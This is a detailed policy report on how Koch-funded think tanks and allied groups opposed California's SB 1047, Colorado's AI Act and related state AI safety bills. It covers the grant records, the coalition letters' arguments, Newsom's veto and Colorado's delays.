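# Koch network grantees' opposition to California SB 1047 and other state AI safety bills

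## The Koch network's technology policy grantees and the bills they opposed

Charles Koch is an American industrialist whose company, Koch, Inc., refines oil, runs pipelines and makes chemicals. For decades he has also funded think tanks, university centres and campaign groups that favour free markets and limited government, and most of that giving now goes by the name Stand Together. Since 2024, some of the policy groups that receive this money have opposed state bills to regulate artificial intelligence, mainly California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Colorado AI Act.

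Trade associations and other think tanks signed some of the same letters to lawmakers as these groups, and only part of the opposition is Koch-funded. In this report, a grantee is an independent organisation that has taken Koch network money; an affiliate is an organisation the network controls, such as the national campaign group Americans for Prosperity; and an ally is a group that signed the same letters but has no documented Koch money.

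### How the money reaches policy groups

Stand Together is an umbrella for several legally separate bodies that share officers and an office building in Arlington, Virginia. Most of the documented grants to technology policy groups appear in Stand Together Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its annual Form 990 tax filing. In 2024 the trust gave about $132 million to more than 200 organisations. About three-quarters of the contributions it received that year came from two other bodies in the network, the Charles Koch Charitable Fund ($63 million) and the Stand Together Foundation ($50 million).

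*Stand Together Trust*, an entry in ProPublica's database of non-profit filings, shows that the trust's expenses grew from $41 million in 2020 to $159 million in 2024. It last lists Charles Koch as a director in 2021. His son Chase Koch was still on the board in 2024, as was Brian Hooks, who runs Stand Together.

Universities receive their Koch network money mainly from a separate body, the Charles Koch Foundation, which Charles Koch chairs. The foundation's tax return for 2024 (Form 990-PF) records $64 million in grants, most of it to universities and their fundraising arms.

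The Koch network funds campaigning through a separate membership body, Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, which collected $207 million in dues in 2023. According to Stand Together Chamber of Commerce's *Form 990* (2024), $130 million of the $161 million it granted in 2023 went to Americans for Prosperity, up from $60 million in 2022 (*Form 990*, 2023). The chamber also controls the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which controls Americans for Prosperity. This control, more than the size of the grants, makes Americans for Prosperity part of the network rather than an outside recipient.

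### Grantees and allies

Tax filings show whether the Koch network funded most of the relevant groups, but the evidence for two is weaker. Geoff Dembicki's article for the climate news site DeSmog, *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, names Stand Together Trust as a supporter of the Foundation for American Innovation but gives no amount or year. *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, a page on the grant data site Kindora, lists a $40,000 grant to TechFreedom in 2023. Kindora's dates for both Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute are one year later than those in the original filings, so the TechFreedom grant was probably made in 2022.

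| Organisation | Amount | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | $5,720,600 | 2024 | Stand Together Trust |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $500,000 | 2024 | Charles Koch Foundation |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $395,318 | 2024 | Stand Together Trust |
| TechFreedom | $280,000 | 2024 | Stand Together Trust |
| TechFreedom | $40,000 | probably 2022 | Kindora |
| R Street Institute | $215,908 | 2024 | Stand Together Trust |
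| R Street Institute | $100,000 | 2023 | Stand Together Chamber of Commerce |
| Mercatus Center | $71,730 | 2024 | Stand Together Trust |
| Foundation for American Innovation | not stated | not stated | Dembicki |
| American Legislative Exchange Council | $297,400 | 2024 | Stand Together Trust |
| American Consumer Institute | $34,000 | 2024 | Stand Together Trust |

The Abundance Institute, a technology think tank in Logan, Utah, received the trust's fourth-largest grant of 2024, which was about 86% of what the trust gave that year to the technology groups in the first eight rows. Neil Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy, previously guided the network's technology grantmaking at Stand Together, according to his Senate biography.

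The Center for Growth and Opportunity is a research centre at Utah State University, also in Logan. The trust listed the purpose of its grant only as "KAP", an abbreviation it did not explain. The Charles Koch Foundation gave the university another $2.5 million but did not name a centre or department, so that sum cannot be counted as funding for the Center.

The same caution applies to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. The foundation's largest grant of 2024 by far, $23,675,637, went to the George Mason University Foundation. Some of it may have reached Mercatus, but the foundation again named no unit, and Koch might wish to support other programmes at the university. The 2024 filings confirm only the $71,730 for Mercatus. Dembicki reports that a Koch foundation gave it millions of dollars in earlier years, so there is little doubt that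 Mercatus is a grantee, but it is unclear how much it receives now.

R Street and TechFreedom are Washington think tanks with long-standing technology programmes, and original filings show that both are grantees. The only evidence that the Foundation for American Innovation, also in Washington, is a grantee comes from press reports, and it was not among the trust's recipients in 2024. It employs Dean Ball, a former Mercatus fellow who went on to advise the White House on AI and help draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

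Five other organisations signed letters against SB 1047. The American Consumer Institute is a small grantee. ALEC Action is the advocacy arm of the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of state legislators and businesses that drafts model bills. The council received a grant, but the available evidence does not show that ALEC Action did. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the International Center for Law and Economics and the trade association NetChoice received nothing from Stand Together Trust or the Charles Koch Foundation in 2024, so they count here as allies.

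That last classification is provisional because it relies on two funders' lists for one year, which may have missed grants from other years or other parts of the network. The trust's filing also doesn't show the final recipients of money that passes through intermediaries. For example, the trust gave $2.7 million to the National Philanthropic Trust, which manages accounts from which donors recommend grants to other organizations.

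### Permissionless innovation

Many of these groups start from an idea in Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation*, which Mercatus published in 2014. Thierer was then at Mercatus and later moved to R Street. The book is about the burden of proof for new technology, and whether the builder must show that it is safe or the critic must show that it is dangerous.

Thierer argues that developers should be free to proceed, leaving courts, insurers, competitors and, where necessary, regulators to deal with harms once they appear. The opposing default is the precautionary principle, under which a developer should show that a technology is acceptably safe before anyone uses it. Thierer's main example is the internet: in the 1990s the US government chose not to license online services in advance, and an industry grew up that no regulator could have planned. In his view, rules against imagined worst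 cases also do harm, but it is hard to see because it consists of products that never came to exist.

The argument works best where harms are small enough to compensate and slow enough to correct. Thierer accepts this, and his book allows for precaution where a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 held that the most capable AI models might cause harm of this kind, so one could agree with nearly everything in the book and still support the bill. The disagreement is over whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, fall within Thierer's exception, and how much evidence a legislature needs before treating them as if they do.

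The permissionless approach seems better suited to the discrimination in hiring and lending that Colorado's law addresses, because that harm happens one person at a time and civil rights law already offers remedies after the fact. But those remedies help only people who know they have a complaint, and an applicant screened out by an automated system may never learn that the system played a part.

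### Koch's business interests in AI

Dembicki gives a less charitable account of the opposition, arguing that the network is promoting an AI agenda that could ultimately profit Koch's oil and gas business. In 2020 Koch, Inc. announced a partnership with C3 AI, a software provider, to improve the performance of products from refined oil to car components. Around the same time it led a $125 million investment in Mesosphere, a cloud computing start-up. More recently its real estate arm has moved into building data centres in cities such as Chicago, Kansas City and Atlanta. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and Koch's companies produce, transport and sell fuels that can generate it.

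Dembicki discusses this alongside the political work of Americans for Prosperity, which objected to the number of state AI proposals and urged the Trump administration to "clear the red tape" for companies that would power data centres. Neither Americans for Prosperity nor Koch, Inc. answered Dembicki's request for comment.

The charitable side of the network has also invested in AI. In 2024 Stand Together Trust put $4.5 million into Trust Ventures AI Fund, a partnership of which it owned 99.79%. Any gains would return to a charity and not to Koch's companies, so the investment is poor evidence of a private profit motive. But the trust made it in the same year that its grantees were arguing over how to regulate AI.

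The grantees' views are older than the AI boom, which is a good answer to the suspicion that the groups invented their principles to suit a donor's investments. Thierer's book came out six years before the C3 AI partnership and eight years before ChatGPT. TechFreedom and Mercatus were making similar arguments about privacy rules and internet regulation well before anyone proposed a law on frontier models.

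This reply does not address the subtler concern that a funder with a stake in AI can pay people who already agree with it, without changing anyone's mind. The reply also fits some groups less well than others. The Abundance Institute, the largest recipient, was founded after ChatGPT's release, even if its staff already held their views before then.

The business argument is much stronger on energy policy than on the four state bills, none of which regulates power stations, pipelines or the construction of data centres. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties on developers of frontier models, and Koch, Inc. is not one. The company would benefit from their defeat at most indirectly, if lighter rules led to faster growth in AI and therefore more demand for electricity and gas. The Colorado act is the exception because it also reached companies that only use AI in decisions such as hiring,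 so a large employer might reasonably dislike it for its direct effect on the business.

### What a general-support grant can show

Most of the grants in the table were for general operating support, which the recipient may spend on salaries, rent or other running costs. Such a grant is evidence that the funder wanted the organisation to continue and expand its work, but not that the funder chose its position on a particular bill or wrote its letter about that bill.

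Stand Together Trust says its award letters prohibit recipients from using the money for lobbying or political purposes. The Charles Koch Foundation answered "No" when the tax authority asked whether it had attempted to influence legislation. Stand Together Chamber of Commerce described somewhat looser terms. Its grant letters prohibit unlawful activity and most political activity, and provide for the return of misused money, but it did not include lobbying in the examples it gave.

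These conditions restrict only how the grant money itself is spent, and a grant that pays the rent frees other income for a letter against a bill. American tax law also allows charities, within limits, to publish critical analysis of legislation without counting it as lobbying, so a ban on lobbying doesn't stop a think tank from publishing criticism of a bill. The conditions are therefore weak evidence about whether Koch money helped the opposition. It almost certainly did, in the sense that the groups had more staff and time than they would have had without it. The difference was probably large for the Abundance Institute.

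The tax filings do not show that the Koch network directed its grantees' opposition to the bills. They contain no grant agreement that names a bill, no correspondence about a draft, and no evidence that a group changed its position after receiving money. Some of the grants also suggest that Koch funding does not depend on a particular position on AI. In 2024 the trust gave $400,000 to RAND, a research organisation whose staff have studied catastrophic risks from AI, and $220,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Chilson's move from grantmaking to the Abundance Institute is more suggestive of direction than any of the sums, because it shows a close working relationship, but Chilson may have held the same opinions in both jobs without instructions from either employer.

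### The four bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its 2025 successor, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publication and reporting requirements for the same kind of risk. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 concerns algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

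## 2024: the letters against California's SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and amended it several times before the legislature passed it in August. Some of the best-known complaints are about wording that the amendments had removed by then, so it matters which version each critic read.

### What the bill required

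The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or was likely to perform about as well on standard tests as one that was. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that certified under penalty of perjury that it could do so avoided most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model as long as safeguards were in place and no unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' yearly reports and charge fees.

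The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A covered model that someone had fine-tuned, or trained further, counted as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required yearly independent audits from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report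 safety incidents to the attorney general.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

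The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the vote as 49–15, although FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes in favour. The Senate approved the changes by 29 to 9 the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

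### The June coalition letter

ALEC Action (2024) reports that a group of policy organisations sent the legislature a letter against the bill on 14 June. The International Center for Law & Economics published the full text with ten signatories, including its own director of innovation policy. Four worked for Koch network grantees: Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, Adam Thierer of R Street, and Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute. The others came from ALEC Action, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Center for Data Innovation and the Digital First Project, along with Vance Ginn, a former chief economist at the White House budget office. The signatories asked Wiener to change the bill substantially or withdraw it, and made four objections.

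### Ruling out misuse before training

By June the bill called its opening test a "limited duty exemption". The signers argued that this exemption applied the precautionary principle and "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused". To qualify, however, a developer only had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would "not come close to possessing" one. The exemption was also optional, and a developer that didn't claim it had to meet the bill's other duties instead.

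The signers were right that it is hard to assess a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, called the arrangement for exempting some models confusing and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which described it as a "perpetual catch-22". The committee's amendments removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter for some companies because every developer of a covered model now had to carry out all the duties. The committee's staff thought it made little sense to excuse some very large models altogether.

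In August, Wiener changed the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The bill's sponsors explained in Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, under which people sue for compensation. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) pointed out that AI developers already owe this duty to others, so the bill would mostly have clarified what they had to do to meet it.

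The August amendments also removed the criminal penalties for perjury (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, had emphasized these penalties in an article quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. He imagined a hacker who writes all the malicious code himself but asks a chatbot for a well-written phishing email, and warned that the chatbot's developer might then face a perjury investigation. The final text would not have covered this case even as a civil matter, because it counted a cyberattack only if the model conducted it or gave "precise instructions" for it, and only if the attack caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

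In an *Open Letter* to Newsom that September, Chilson also objected to the reasonable care standard, arguing that it would "freeze AI safety practices at their current state" because the safest course in court is to do what everyone else does. His argument has some merit, because one factor in judging a developer's care was whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its peers, which gives a cautious company a reason to copy them. But a superior protocol would have counted in the developer's favour, and ordinary negligence law creates the same incentive to conform.

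### Compliance costs and fees

The signers' second objection was that the bill would be expensive and drive companies out of California. They pointed to the fees for the Frontier Model Division, which the June text set at "an amount sufficient to cover the reasonable costs" of running the division, and to the duty to follow safety guidance from several sources.

The August amendments dealt with both complaints. They removed the Division and its fees from the bill. The first version had required developers to "implement all covered guidance", but the final one required them only to "consider" guidance and industry best practices. Other costs rose, however. Independent audits were optional when the coalition wrote its letter. The June amendments made them compulsory from 2028, and the final bill brought the date forward to 2026.

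The signers did not estimate the cost of compliance. The bill applied only to models with more than $100 million in computing costs, so testing and audits would have had to be very expensive to change a developer's plans.

Wiener responded to the claim that companies would leave California in a letter to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, which appeared as Safe Secure AI's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had been wrong, and that moving would not help because the bill's duties applied to any developer doing business in the state. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, nonetheless wrote in the September open letter that his company had begun to move its offices out of the state.

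### The compute threshold

The coalition's third objection, to the definition of a covered model, is the best of the four. The bill measured a model's cost at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The signers pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a company that trained a model above the threshold would face regulation while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later might not.

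Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a given amount of training computation halves every year. The cost of a $120 million training run would fall below the $100 million threshold in about three months and reach about $85 million in six. The first company's model would therefore be covered, but an equally powerful model trained by the second company six months later would not. A $400 million run would stay above the threshold for two years, so the problem is worst for models that only just qualify.

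The signers exaggerated in saying that the first company would be regulated "in perpetuity". Most of the duties would have applied to a particular model, and a developer could have ended them by withdrawing it. But the amendments did not solve the underlying problem. From 2027 a state agency could have updated the threshold number of operations, but according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* it could not have changed the dollar amounts. The Assembly committee's staff accepted that the legislature might have to act again if the cost of training dangerous models fell below $100 million.

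In support of the dollar threshold, Wiener stressed that it would exempt most smaller start-ups (Fortune, 2024). But it also exempts the later, cheaper model, and it is difficult to see how a fixed dollar amount could exempt those start-ups without exempting that model too.

The number of operations was also an uncertain test. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most advanced models of mid-2024 used roughly a tenth of the computation needed to qualify. They thought that as training data and model designs improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day be able to cause a critical harm. They also thought that models trained with 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold, might turn out to be harmless. Until 2027, the bill would not have covered a dangerous model below its threshold, whatever the model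 cost.

This supports the coalition's criticism of the definition but not necessarily its conclusion. The signers feared that the bill would penalise investment, whereas the staff also worried that it might miss dangerous models. A legislator worried about those models might lower the threshold, test what models can do, or regulate every large developer, and any of these could cover more than SB 1047 did. One who doubts the danger might decide not to legislate, on the grounds that no definition will last. The February version had a clause on similar performance that would probably have covered models that did as much with less computation, but Wiener had dropped it by June.

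### Open-source models

The fourth objection concerned models that developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The signers called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

Much of the public argument was about the shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch. The amendments met their complaint by limiting a "full shutdown" in the final text to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Wiener told Lofgren that a developer would not have to shut down a model that was no longer in its possession.

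Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Chamber of Progress also quoted, warned that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". The final bill required only reasonable care, so it did not make developers liable for everything other people did with their models. But it did require them to test for the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

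The Assembly committee's staff had their own doubts about whether a developer could do this. They noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. If so little training can undo a model's safeguards, a developer might have no way to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

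Whether the bill would have phased out open-source models near the frontier therefore depends on how dangerous those models become. It would have let developers publish models that could not materially help anyone cause a catastrophe. It might well have amounted to a ban on publishing models that could, but its supporters would presumably have wanted that.

### The August letter

On 27 August, the day before the Assembly vote, eight organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill. Two of them, R Street and TechFreedom, are grantees. The rest were mostly business and technology groups, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Bay Area Council. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged that Wiener had made several amendments in good faith, but argued that they could not fix the bill's main fault, which was regulating the development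 of models instead of their misuse.

They preferred laws that punish people who misuse AI. This approach is reasonable for fraud but weak against a biological attack, because the attacker may not fear punishment.

The letter's boldest new claim was that the harms were "entirely theoretical". Nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties, and the signers cited research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". But the bill was largely about people using models to do harm, and a model can give someone dangerous instructions without learning anything independently. Wiener had already told Lofgren that OpenAI and Anthropic identified chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

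The signers again objected to the cost threshold, arguing that no average market price exists because cloud providers negotiate prices privately. This is a fair criticism, although the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate of the cost. The signers were also right that the amendments had reduced CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, to a plan that might never get funding.

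### The veto and Thierer's response

Newsom (2024) agreed with the letters on some points and flatly disagreed on others.

| Issue | The coalition letters | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Size as the test | Penalises investment and is hard to measure | Smaller models may be equally or more dangerous |
| What to regulate | Misuse, not development | The bill ignores whether a system is used in high-risk settings |
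| Catastrophic risk | "Entirely theoretical" (August) | Rejects the view that there is "no problem here to solve" |
| When to act | Punish those who misuse AI (August) | "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" |
| California's role | The state would be "an unfortunate outlier" (June) | A California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| Innovation | The bill would chill it | The bill might curtail it |
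| Open-source models | A gradual phasing out (June) | Not mentioned |

Newsom and the June signers both disliked the threshold, but Newsom's reason points towards covering more models. Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these concerns while there was time to amend it (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

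Thierer welcomed the veto the next day in a commentary for the R Street Institute, calling the bill part of "a sweeping war on computation". Thierer argued that regulators should address what AI systems do in the world and leave their underlying capabilities alone. The commentary quotes Newsom approvingly on innovation and science but leaves out the governor's statements that California had a role and could not wait for a catastrophe. Thierer also predicted that other states would turn to bills like Colorado's.

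Two of Thierer's arguments are hard to reconcile with those of the other critics. Thierer objected that SB 1047 applied to companies outside California. If it did, companies had little to gain by leaving the state, which undercuts the June letter's warning that they would leave. Thierer also recommended relying on targeted regulation and tort liability, but tort law already uses the reasonable care standard that Chilson had said would freeze safety practices, although under SB 1047 the state could have enforced that standard before anyone was hurt.

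### Who influenced the veto

The grantees were a small part of the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill by early April (CalChamber 2024), two months before the June letter, and led a coalition of business groups against it. The Assembly committee's analysis lists 19 registered opponents, almost all business or trade associations and none of them Koch grantees, though the June letter may have arrived too late to be included. The analysis quotes the Chamber on both the exemption and the shutdown requirement, and the committee later amended both.

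AI companies had more direct access. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and Fortune reported that OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists. Wiener amended the bill to narrow the attorney general's power to sue after Anthropic proposed the change, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, Fortune (2024) reported.

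Members of Congress from Newsom's own party probably gave him the most political cover for the veto. On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats wrote to him opposing the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also publicly opposed it. The grantees used these politicians' opposition to support their case, rather than the reverse. Their own August letter quotes the eight members of Congress, and Thierer's commentary quotes Pelosi.

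Newsom named no letter or lobbyist in his veto message, so any account of what persuaded him is partly guesswork. He came closest to the grantees' arguments in preferring to regulate uses of AI rather than models. But the Chamber of Commerce had already complained in June that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", so Newsom need not have taken the idea from R Street or TechFreedom. Five of the 228 signers of the September open letter were from the Abundance Institute; the others included founders, investors, academics and engineers who had their own reasons to oppose the bill. Newsom would probably have vetoed it without the grantees' opposition.

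## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, addressed AI's role in decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire, rather than catastrophes. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who made his fortune in technology, signed it on 17 May 2024, four months before the veto of SB 1047. The Colorado act never took effect, because the legislature delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026.

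### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, consequential decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing, schooling, insurance and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of these systems and the companies that used them, called deployers, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. NAAG's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the definition covered differences in "treatment or impact", so a system could discriminate without anyone intending it.

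Suppose an employer buys a vendor's system to rank job applicants, and the system marks people down for career gaps. It might reject more women than men, although neither company meant it to. The vendor, as developer, would have had to give the employer information about the system, including the documents needed for an impact assessment. It would also have had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If the vendor discovered that the system had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

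The employer, as deployer, would have needed a risk management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly check for discrimination. It would have had to tell applicants about the system and let them correct wrong personal data. Rejected applicants could have appealed, with human review if technically feasible.

A company that met these requirements was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. EFF, a digital rights group, called it "a solid foundation" but wanted individuals to be able to sue, because no agency could pursue every violation.

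### Polis's reservations

Polis criticised the act in his signing statement, writing that it would "create a complex compliance regime", that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", and that Congress should preempt state laws of this kind. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quoted the statement at length and agreed with nearly all of it. R Street had already criticised a similar bill in Connecticut, but in Colorado it was largely endorsing the governor's own objections.

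The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the state's main union federation opposed the bill at a House hearing on 4 May 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). The Colorado Technology Association, bankers, insurers and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado asked for amendments. The summary lists no speakers from Koch network grantees or Americans for Prosperity.

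### Whether existing discrimination law was enough

R Street argued that many laws already prohibit discrimination, and that officials should use them before adding new rules for AI. Jon Caldara is president of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver. In *Gov. Jared Polis loves AI to death* (Caldara, 2025), he compared AI to a baseball bat, which someone can use in a hate crime that the manufacturer never intended. The comparison fits the hiring example poorly, because a ranking system helps choose which applicants the employer rejects, while a bat has no part in choosing the victim.

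This argument is also in tension with the complaint about intent. Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* objected that plaintiffs in most Colorado discrimination cases must prove intent, whereas the act would have required only a statistical pattern of unequal results. If that is right, existing state law would often not help the women in the example. One can still argue that unintended disparities should be lawful, but that is different from arguing that the law already deals with them. The standard was not new, either. Federal employment law has allowed claims over unintended disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971.

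Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law* replied that workers and consumers often don't know that AI played a role in a decision. EFF added that impact assessments make companies look for problems before anyone complains. This is a good reply, since an applicant sees only their own rejection and only the employer or vendor can see the pattern across applicants.

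Marshall (2024), writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress, suggested that Polis take a middle course by vetoing the bill and strengthening the state's existing laws on discrimination, housing and equal pay. In doing so, Marshall at least conceded that those laws might have gaps.

R Street's position was less clear. It endorsed Polis's complaint that the act regulated results, but then argued that AI oversight should focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes". Caldara also quoted the governor's complaint, then said the law "doesn't target outcomes". Both probably objected mainly to the timing. The act made companies search for discrimination in advance, whereas R Street and Caldara wanted officials to act on proven cases. R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* (2025) called this permissionless approach a "try-first" mentality.

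The same commentary claimed that the act imposed a "guilty-until-proven-innocent standard". This is misleading, because a company that had done the required work would have started with the presumption in its favour. R Street also doubted that developers could remove bias from their models, since correcting one bias can produce another. But the act required only reasonable care, so developers would not have had to remove all bias.

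### Small firms and unclear terms

R Street warned that the paperwork would burden small AI providers most, especially open-source developers. The act partly addressed this concern by excusing deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement, if they did not train the system on their own data and met other conditions. Small developers had no such exemption, so R Street's warning was better founded for them.

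Estimates of the cost varied widely. Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank, calculated that compliance in human resources alone would cost the state 1,480 jobs and $171 million of output in 2030, about 0.03% of Colorado's economy. In The Colorado Sun (2026), Kyle Shannon, a Denver start-up founder who testified against the bill, cited an estimate of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion. That dollar figure is about 30 times as large, presumably because it covers far more than human resources.

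The critics had a stronger case when they called the act vague. The Reason Foundation asked whether software that only filtered out incomplete job applications would count as high-risk. The act's exclusion for systems intended for narrow procedural tasks might have covered such software, but an employer could not have been sure. Consumer Reports replied that the law applied only when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision with a significant impact, but the critics also found "substantial factor" unclear.

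Civil rights and consumer advocates wanted wide definitions. The public interest coalition that addressed the state's AI task force argued that such definitions made the law harder to evade, and most of its members would have preferred an even broader law. But Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, also called it "problematic" and said it needed fixing. His criticism makes the complaint about drafting more persuasive than if it had come only from opponents of regulation.

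### The Future of Privacy Forum and bills in other states

The Colorado act closely followed a Connecticut bill by Senator James Maroney, according to a brief by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy non-profit. After the veto of SB 1047, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute predicted that other states would take up bills like Colorado's and Connecticut's, and that "a major policy battle" would follow over their impact assessments and audits.

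The forum had been working with a group of lawmakers from several states who were developing such bills, and R Street and the Mercatus Center criticised its role. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, an excerpt from a news report, describes how Thierer challenged the forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media on 24 January 2025 about promoting the legislation. Polonetsky answered that the forum was a "neutral facilitator". A month later the forum left the working group, saying it wanted to be seen as politically neutral.

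Thierer had questioned that neutrality, so the criticism probably contributed to the forum's withdrawal. This is the grantees' clearest effect on the dispute, although it changed only who was helping the lawmakers and not what any law required. Consumer groups disliked the bills too, because companies could avoid the requirements through "sufficient human review", which might mean one employee approving whatever the software recommended.

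In March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed his state's version of the Colorado act, citing existing protections and the risk to jobs and investment. The same month, the sponsor of the Texas bill drastically cut back its provisions. Bills in Georgia and Illinois modelled on Colorado's failed to become law, the University of Denver reports.

Connecticut did legislate in 2026, but its new duties for employers rely more on disclosure. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that employers there must now say in layoff notices whether AI was a cause, and cannot cite their use of an automated system as a defence against a discrimination claim. Further disclosure duties begin in October 2027. Thierer was right about what legislators would propose, but most of the proposals failed or became much weaker.

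### The 2025 delay

Colorado's legislature first tried to amend its act in spring 2025. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called the proposed changes "inadequate" and recommended a delay if lawmakers could not improve them before the session ended. The bill failed. By then Polis also favoured postponing the act from February 2026 to January 2027.

Polis called a special session in August, mainly to close a budget gap. On its first day, 21 August, the Independence Institute organised a coalition letter, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025). Four of the 20 signatories were grantees or their employees: Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Thierer, Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, and TechFreedom itself. Americans for Prosperity did not sign. The other signatories included NetChoice, ALEC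 Action, several state think tanks and a few businesses.

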